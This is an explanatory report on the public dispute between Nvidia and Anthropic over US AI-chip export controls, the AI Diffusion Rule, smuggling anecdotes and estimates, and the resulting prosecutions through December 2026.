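# The public dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic over chip export controls and AI risk

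## What do Nvidia and Anthropic do, and which rules were they arguing about?

Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips (processors for training and running artificial intelligence models), and Anthropic, a company that develops such models, have disagreed in public since the spring of 2025. They first disagreed over US export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Anthropic asked the government to tighten an upcoming rule on AI chips and said smugglers were carrying chips into China. Nvidia called the stories "tall tales". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then rejected warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about job losses and danger from AI. Smuggling was still an issue on 3 December 2026, when senators questioned Huang about it at a public hearing, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*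 (2026).

### The two companies

Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games. The graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia introduced in 1999, draws moving pictures by doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. AI models turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. According to ABC News, Nvidia redirected its investment towards AI after AlexNet's success.

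Games are now a small part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue came from data centres, the warehouses of servers where AI models run. Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Huang has led the company throughout, apart from a short break in the autumn of 2026, when he resigned and the board then reinstated him. When Nvidia announced his return on 23 November, it said that independent directors would continue to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and that a new board committee would oversee export compliance.

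Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Customers use Claude online and pay by subscription or by usage; Anthropic does not publish the trained models. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It is a safety-focused lab, meaning it cites the dangers of AI as a reason for its existence and its policy positions. It is also a large business. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before offering shares to the public, dates from 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of that power comes from Nvidia chips, so the two opponents also do business with each other.

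### Why model developers need so many chips

A model like Claude is a very long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the output is close to meaningless. During training, developers repeatedly feed the model large quantities of data, measure how poor its output is, and adjust the weights slightly to improve it. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of AI chips working together for several months or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that the two companies would argue about.

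Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a common unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and developers achieve perhaps 40% of that in practice. At roughly that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 8,000 years, 1,700 of them four to five years, and 50,000 about two months. The figures of 10^26 operations, 1,700 chips and 50,000 chips come up again in the rule. Once a developer has trained a model, it needs more chips to run the model for customers.

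Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, therefore largely determines how fast a developer can improve its frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the compute used in training as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and noted that leading developers were increasing it several-fold each year. Compute is also easier to withhold than the other ingredients, because the basic design of most models is public but only a few companies can make the chips, which also need scarce high-bandwidth memory.

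Anthropic built its policy on this point. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the 30 April post that opened the dispute, the company argued that by 2027 countries with older chips could face training costs ten times higher than countries with the best American chips. It based the forecast on computing power doubling every two years. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes six to seven years to open, so the forecast better fits a country still using chips from about 2020 than one that keeps improving its own chips or getting American ones by other means.

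### How the United States controls chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. It lists the goods that need a licence and sets a policy for judging applications. An exporter can expect to get the licence under a "presumption of approval" and to be refused under a "presumption of denial". Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS moved sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements, and sends officials to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be.

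In late August 2022 the US government notified Nvidia and its rival AMD that they would need a licence to export certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. A general rule followed on 7 October. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It also extended to some goods made in foreign factories, which matters because Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies manufacture them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as reasons for the rule.

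A control of this kind has to define an "advanced" chip by numerical limits, so a chip designer can make chips that stay within them. The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, including the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded by making versions for China, the H800 and A800. In the A800, it slowed the link between chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the H800 for its language model, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress.

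In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by switching to a test based on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and its TPP per unit of area. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more fell under the strictest controls, and the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS also began to require licences for sales of these chips anywhere in the world to companies with a parent in China.

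Nvidia then designed the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it weaker for training models but still useful for running trained ones. The H20 complied with the thresholds BIS had set, but it also gave China a chip that supported the work those thresholds were meant to slow. The Congressional Research Service discusses such chips among the "workarounds" that gaps in the controls made possible. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well.

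### The AI Diffusion Rule

Controls on China did not settle what happened to chips in other countries. In its last days, the Biden administration addressed this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions based on where the buyer was located and where its parent company had its headquarters. Analysts describe this as a three-tier system.

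Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy chips there without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on to a forbidden user. Tier 3 was China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo; the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists more than twenty. The strict existing rules still applied to them. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Yemen, and most of the rule's provisions dealt with this tier. A company from a tier 2 country had three ways to get chips.

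| Route for a tier 2 company | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a licence | 26.9 million for each buyer in each calendar year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence, with a presumption of approval until the country reaches its cap | 790 million for each country, for 2025 to 2027 together | 50,000 |
| Approval as a "national validated end user", after a security review | 1.58 billion for each company in each country by the end of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 |

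The conversions into H100s come from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A government that gave the US government security assurances could double its country's cap. Chips bought by approved operators did not count against that cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. American cloud companies could apply for a broader approval to build data centres abroad, on condition that they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country.

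BIS set the limits for approved operators so that their data centres would stay about a year, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models. Because the limits were set in computing power instead of number of chips, operators would have been allowed fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that a limit equal to 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the later GB300s. It warned that countries held back in this way might turn to Chinese technology or build their own.

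Anthropic objected to the first row of the table. It said countries in tier 2 could buy 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without permission, and it asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to lower the limit because smugglers could make several purchases just under it. That description is imprecise, because under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) the limit applies to a single buyer over a calendar year. The rule counted the buyer's shipments from all sellers, so a company could not legally have bought more by splitting its order. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate. But a smuggler can register more than one company. Thirty shell companies, each with its own allowance, could together have bought about 50,000 H100s in a year, as many as the cap for an entire country over three years.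 Anthropic's concern therefore still holds, though it depends on how easily BIS could have spotted companies with a common owner.

A separate part of the rule dealt with model weights. Someone who steals a finished model's weights doesn't need the chips that trained it, and can immediately copy the file anywhere. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. CSIS estimated that the threshold was about ten times the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Applications for destinations outside tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt, as was any closed model less capable than the best open one. Customers abroad could still use closed models over the internet. Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, had closed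 frontier models at stake, so it was supporting a control on its own future products.

The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply and invited comments until the same day. Anthropic's submission was one of those comments. Companies never had to comply, because BIS announced on 13 May that it was dropping the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also told its officers not to enforce it.

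### Smuggling, diversion and remote access

People who argue about chips "getting to China" often mean different things, which the law treats differently. One is smuggling, which means moving controlled chips across a border illegally. Anthropic's best-known example was processors hidden in a prosthetic baby bump.

Diversion is broader than smuggling. It covers any route by which chips that a seller may lawfully supply to one buyer reach another who isn't allowed to have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to reports of Chinese companies that used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips. The sale to the subsidiary can look ordinary to Nvidia or its distributor. If someone later ships the chips to China without a licence, that is also smuggling, so the same consignment may be called either.

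With remote access, a company in China rents time on chips in a foreign data centre and uses them over the internet, so no chips are shipped to China. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, and engineers in Beijing could train a model on the chips there. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, another Washington think tank, describes this as access to advanced compute without any transfer of hardware, which is why controls on shipping chips largely miss it. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted some remote access by requiring tier 1 buyers to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Congress was still discussing whether to restrict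 remote access.

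## What did the two companies say about chip smuggling in spring 2025?

Anthropic had sent the government most of its proposals eight weeks before the dispute began. On 6 March 2025, it responded to a White House request for suggestions for a national AI Action Plan with a submission that proposed four changes to chip policy (Anthropic, 2025).

One of Anthropic's proposals was to control exports of the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence. Anthropic accepted that the H20 was worse than the H100 for the initial training of a model, but argued that it was very good at generating text. That matters for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Much of the computing in this stage goes into producing the attempts. The H20 could therefore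 still help a Chinese developer train models, even though Nvidia had weakened it for training, and Anthropic called this a loophole.

Anthropic also wanted the United States to require agreements with the governments of countries with a high risk of smuggling before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Those countries would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic's remaining requests were to give BIS more money to enforce the rules and to lower the number of chips that buyers in tier 2 countries could get without a licence. It suggested letting the End-User Review Committee, an existing government committee with four members, set the new number.

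By late April the Trump administration had restricted the H20. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, welcomed that decision and repeated the other requests almost word for word. It added that the agreements between governments should cover remote access. It also proposed loosening the rule so that tier 2 countries with secure data centres and good controls of their own could move up a tier and buy more chips.

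Above all, Anthropic wanted the government to keep the 15 May deadline, even if officials meant to change the rule later, because a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile. It cited the H20, of which Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth, about 1.3 million chips, before the restriction, after receiving about a million in 2024. Those purchases were legal, so they support the point about stockpiling but aren't evidence of smuggling.

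Anthropic saw the issue as urgent because it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, perhaps by 2027. It believed that the first nation to develop such systems would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese developers were short of compute, and DeepSeek's founder had named the chip embargo as his main constraint. Anthropic cited estimates that American labs had been increasing their training compute fivefold each year since late 2021, and Chinese labs only threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by two-thirds every year. Smuggled chips would slow that growth, so Anthropic treated enforcement as part of export control policy.

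On 30 April, Anthropic published a summary of the submission as a blog post. Both texts contain the sentence that caused the trouble, in which Anthropic wrote that smugglers had used "creative methods to circumvent export controls", such as hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing GPUs with live lobsters. The submission cited a news story for each anecdote in its footnotes and followed them with three much larger cases. The post left out the footnotes and mentioned "documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips" just before the anecdotes, so a reader could easily have taken the anecdotes for examples of the multimillion-dollar trade.

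### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered on 1 May with a short statement to news outlets. Its spokesperson said American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" and not tell "tall tales" about smugglers hiding "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in baby bumps or beside lobsters (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025).

The spokesperson also said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and "highly capable AI experts at every layer of the AI stack", meaning every level from chips to finished applications. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025) quotes the statement's closing sentence in full: "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI."

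Nolan presented that sentence as an accusation that Anthropic was trying to manipulate regulators. Taken literally, though, its subject is America, and it makes a claim about national policy, that the United States can't win in AI by restricting what others may buy. It was probably aimed at Anthropic too, since Nvidia was rebuking a company that had just lobbied a regulator. But Nvidia did not explicitly accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wanted the rule as protection from its own competitors.

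The sentence about researchers matters more to Nvidia's argument than the joke about lobsters. If China has the people to design good chips and models by itself, withholding American chips makes American companies lose sales and delays China very little. Huang had recently made this case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, telling its members that the American chip industry was already being pushed out of China and that the Diffusion Rule, if it took effect without significant changes, would force it to "similarly retreat from the rest of the world". He said the Chinese company Huawei was already moving into the markets that Americans left. In the same period, according to TechSpot, he said the two countries were "very, very close" in AI.

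This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone smuggles chips, but smuggling counts against it, since people who break the law to get Nvidia's chips presumably find the Chinese alternatives worse or too scarce. Anthropic argued in its submission that smuggling showed how much Chinese AI depended on American computing power.

After Nvidia's statement, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that "National security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that Anthropic stood by its submission. The spokesperson called shell companies and smuggling a "well-documented issue".

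### Where the two stories came from

A woman did try to smuggle processors into China under a false belly. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022) reports that Chinese customs officers stopped her on 25 November 2022 as she crossed from Macau into the mainland city of Zhuhai. She told them she was five or six months pregnant, but she looked closer to giving birth. They found 202 processors and nine smartphones under the prosthetic.

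Liu's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* identified the processors, from a photograph of the haul, as apparently Intel's 12th-generation Alder Lake chips. These are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a desktop computer, and Nvidia did not make them. Liu recommended them for gaming. The October 2022 controls on AI chips were seven weeks old, but their performance limits were far above what any desktop processor could reach. Anthropic could have known what the woman was carrying, because the headline in its footnote includes the words "Intel Alder Lake CPUs".

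The lobster case was also real. On 28 April 2023, officers in Hong Kong searched a private car that was leaving for the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The driver had declared it empty, but they found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot, none of it on a cargo manifest. They arrested the driver and his passenger. Hong Kong Customs (2023) valued the lobsters and cards together at about HK$600,000 (roughly US$76,500).

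These cards carried old Nvidia GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* repeats another source's identification of them as the Quadro K2200, an entry-level card from 2014, and PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* names the same model. If each of the K2200's 640 cores performs two operations per cycle, at about a billion cycles a second, the card performs about 1.3 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of about 40, compared with the threshold of 4,800 that BIS adopted six months after the seizure.

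If the identifications from the photographs are right, neither haul contained a controlled AI chip. The motive in both cases was more likely tax. Hong Kong has no sales tax, and Tom's Hardware puts the mainland rate at up to 13%, so it is worth carrying ordinary electronics across the border undeclared. Couriers had also tried to smuggle memory cards inside a bicycle frame and 240 desktop processors taped to a man's body. Bloomberg attributes iPhone smuggling on this route to import taxes, but it also links the wider underground chip market to the global shortage that began in 2020 and to the new American controls.

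The officers in both cases were enforcing Chinese and Hong Kong customs law. Neither authority was required to enforce US restrictions, and the Hong Kong announcement doesn't mention them. Seizures at this border are therefore weak evidence that people are evading US export rules. Anthropic's words "processors" and "GPUs" were accurate, but it had no good grounds for saying that the smugglers were trying "to circumvent export controls".

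### Three claims in one argument

The two companies were arguing about whether the two incidents took place, whether smugglers carry AI chips on their bodies or among other goods, and whether AI chips reach China illegally in large numbers. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Both incidents took place. Customs authorities announced them and published photographs. TechSpot thought Nvidia was denying them and found the denial confusing, but Nvidia's wording was narrower. Its spokesperson ridiculed the idea that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" travelled this way, and a desktop processor is none of the three in the sense Nvidia meant. Combs, in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, traced Anthropic's footnotes to the news stories and likewise concluded that the hardware was far less powerful than AI chips. But Nvidia's phrase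 "tall tales" suggests invention, and anyone who read only its statement would have thought Anthropic had made the stories up.

Nvidia was right about Anthropic's two examples but wrong in general about whether AI chips travel this way. Anthropic could have cited a much better example. The Wall Street Journal had already found a Chinese student who took six Nvidia chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, through customs in Singapore for a fee of $600, as Semafor reported. He packed them with his personal belongings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*.

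A complete rack of Nvidia's newest chips is too large to hide under a coat, but a single card or module fits in a suitcase. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* adds that ordinary high-end graphics cards, which are large and heavy, are good enough for training smaller models. Couriers can't supply a frontier developer, though, because carrying 50,000 chips at six per trip would take more than 8,000 trips. The Journal had found a network of sellers, some of whom offered complete eight-chip servers for about $300,000. Semafor judged that the whole network could serve small research institutions and startups but not a technology giant.

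Anthropic's claim that chips were being smuggled in large numbers matters most for policy, and Nvidia did not answer it in its statement of 1 May. Anthropic had offered three pieces of evidence in its submission, and their quality varies considerably.

Anthropic cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic also gave a figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s, or around $23,500 each, so hardly any of the 53,000 chips can have been AI chips of that class. The operation also began two years before the United States controlled such chips.

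Anthropic also wrote that prosecutors in Singapore had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. This case is much more relevant, but the charge was fraud. In February 2025, police and customs officers raided more than 20 sites and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them. Lim (2025) described the case only as "reportedly tied to the possible smuggling of chips into China", and the Reuters headline in Anthropic's footnote also calls it a fraud case. The case gave good reason to suspect smuggling in April 2025, but Anthropic wrote about it with more confidence than the charges supported.

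The remaining item, and the best of the three, was an article in The Information, a technology news site, which Anthropic cited for the claim that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had also published their own investigations, and Epoch AI, a research group, describes the 2024 reporting as widespread evidence that banned chips were reaching China. In June 2025 researchers estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025), an announcement from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

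Huang himself responded to the larger claim on 17 May, four days after the government dropped the Diffusion Rule. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg News in Taipei, as Droulers reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). He argued that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, which can hold 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it in a pocket or backpack. He also said that Nvidia's customers know diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying, so they "monitor themselves very carefully".

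Huang's point about weight applies to couriers, but a shell company can order a two-ton rack and have a freight firm deliver it like any other machine. The reports of smuggling up to then had also mostly concerned older and smaller servers. His point about customers is better. A large cloud company has a strong reason not to resell its chips, since it would risk losing its supply. But that risk would not deter a company set up to make a single purchase, which was the kind of buyer Anthropic had warned about. Huang also went well beyond his spokesperson's statement, which had mocked two stories. He denied that there was evidence of any diversion, when three men in Singapore were already facing charges.

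## How many chips were smuggled, and was Nvidia right to doubt it?

Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and reporters can ask about stock. American law forbids sending the chips there without a licence, and these illegal shipments are discovered mostly through indictments and missing inventory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on both kinds of evidence, which together allow us to test Huang's claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

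### Counting the dealers

Smuggling seems to have grown very quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. In an estimate CNAS announced in June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the 2024 figure at about 140,000. Their estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000, according to Epoch.

Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Newspapers provide the best evidence on the number of dealers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Many of the Journal's sellers had dozens of chips a month, while one of the Times's sellers described a single order for 2,000.

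Epoch, which adopted this part of the method, allows for 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips, which gives roughly 118,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, so the estimate depends mainly on sales per dealer, which nobody has measured. Dealers may also exaggerate their stock to a caller, and two dealers can offer the same chips.

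CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) adds that Chinese buyers have an incentive to smuggle American chips, because these perform better than the chips they can get legally, are in better supply and come with more mature software. That incentive makes a large smuggling trade plausible but doesn't establish its size.

On 24 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). The chips included the B200, a Blackwell model that Nvidia has never been allowed to sell there. One company in Anhui province and its affiliates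 had sold nearly $400 million of ready-built racks since mid-May. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* gives a price of $489,000 per rack, which works out to around 800 racks.

The $1 billion is itself an estimate, which the newspaper derived from contracts it had reviewed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). Black-market prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so the money bought fewer chips than it would have legally. Epoch converts it to about 24,000 chips. But the reporters presumably saw only some of the contracts, and even 24,000 chips in three months is about half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary tier 2 country over three years.

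### From court cases to 660,000 chips

Epoch published the most thorough estimate on 29 April 2026. Its median figure for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s in computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were more powerful than the H100. If the median is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power for AI. Epoch counted only hardware that physically entered China, so the estimate excludes chips used remotely from China.

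Half of Epoch's method starts from twelve alleged diversions, drawn from indictments and news reports, that add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for chips that may never have reached China, allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and smuggling that escaped notice. It chose a range for each adjustment instead of a single number, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. A simplified version, with one middle value for each step, shows how the estimate is calculated.

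| Step | Value used | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro case: servers worth $2.5 billion | 75% reached China (Epoch allows 50% to 100%) | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 50,000 missing chips | Half reached China (Epoch allows none to all) | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | All reached China | 28,000 |
| Sum of the cases | | 190,000 |
| After removing false or exaggerated claims | 80% accurate | 152,000 |
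| After adding undetected smuggling | 25% of smuggling detected | 608,000 |

Epoch's full simulation gave a somewhat lower median for this half, about 530,000. The detection rate, in the last row, matters most. If investigators and journalists had found 80% of all smuggling, the total would be 190,000, and if they had found 10%, it would be 1.5 million. Those two results span nearly all of Epoch's range for this half, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Yet the detection rate is a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch gives its upper end as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* offers some support for a low rate, arguing that people underestimate how many tactics smugglers have and how well those tactics work together.

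The other half counts dealers, much as CNAS did, and comes to about 700,000. Epoch averaged the two halves, with more weight on the court cases. Both halves have a long tail of very high values, so averaging pulled the median up to 660,000. Averaging also made the final range narrower than that of either half. The narrower range would be justified if the halves were independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. For example, Supermicro servers appear in both the Financial Times report and the largest indictment.

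For the same reason, the agreement between the published estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but its analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch also modelled the dealer half of its estimate on CNAS's work.

Even at Epoch's low figure of 290,000, smuggling was a large trade. China had legally imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, and Epoch puts their combined computing power at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers had probably brought in more than that by the end of the year. Anthropic's claim of "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips" was, if anything, cautious.

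### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The cases involve from a few hundred to many thousands of chips, and courts have tested only some of the claims.

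Prosecutors in Florida told the court that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and used it to ship 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the authorities stopped two more attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s.

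Another alleged scheme failed. Prosecutors say that three men planned to buy servers through sham customers in Thailand, and that one texted another: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." In October 2023, according to the authorities, one of the men ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence. A company's compliance checks blocked the order, and an attempt to buy 500 more also failed. The authorities arrested one of the men in March 2026, and the other two surrendered. Gerut wrote in May that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

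A case against the company Hao Global gives firmer evidence because it ended in a plea deal. Based on that deal, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, slightly more than the yearly allowance of 1,700 that Anthropic had wanted the government to cut.

The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, a California company that builds them with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. They allege that the men sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company in Southeast Asia, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors say the front company had nowhere to store or use so many machines. They specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. If so, the servers were arriving in the same weeks that Nvidia mocked Anthropic's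 "tall tales" and Huang denied there was any evidence of diversion.

Prosecutors say the conspirators used "dummy" servers, replicas of machines already on their way to China, to pass inspections meant to catch this kind of scheme (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang, and says some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China.

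Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process. An insider's guilty plea makes it hard to dismiss the whole case as invention, but the $2.5 billion figure remains an allegation.

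### Has anyone established that Megaspeed diverted chips?

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's calculation counts the difference of 50,000 as "missing chips". Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China, because the gap could have innocent causes, such as machines in storage or in transit.

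The December indictment is more specific. Prosecutors allege that Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). The alleged messages about this business date from April 2025. Supermicro says it had blocked Megaspeed two months earlier, which would explain the use of a front company.

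Neither the gap nor the indictment establishes that Megaspeed diverted chips. The Justice Department is still investigating the company, but prosecutors haven't charged it and no court has ruled on its conduct. The Commerce Department has blacklisted seven Southeast Asian firms, including three with Megaspeed in their names. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and calls its business "legitimate and lawful".

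Most of Epoch's total would remain even if Megaspeed were completely exonerated. Removing the 56,000 H100-equivalents listed for Megaspeed in the table lowers the simplified calculation from about 610,000 to 430,000. Epoch also treated Megaspeed and the Supermicro case as separate, but prosecutors have since connected them. Epoch may therefore have counted some chips twice, and correcting for that would also lower the total.

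### How Nvidia's account changed

Nvidia responded to the Financial Times report in July 2025 by saying that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* (2025) reports that the company also continued to deny that there was any evidence of diversion. Its emphasis had changed by May 2026, after the Supermicro arrest, when a spokesperson told Gerut that Nvidia's own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The spokesperson also said that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia would not service or support the machines.

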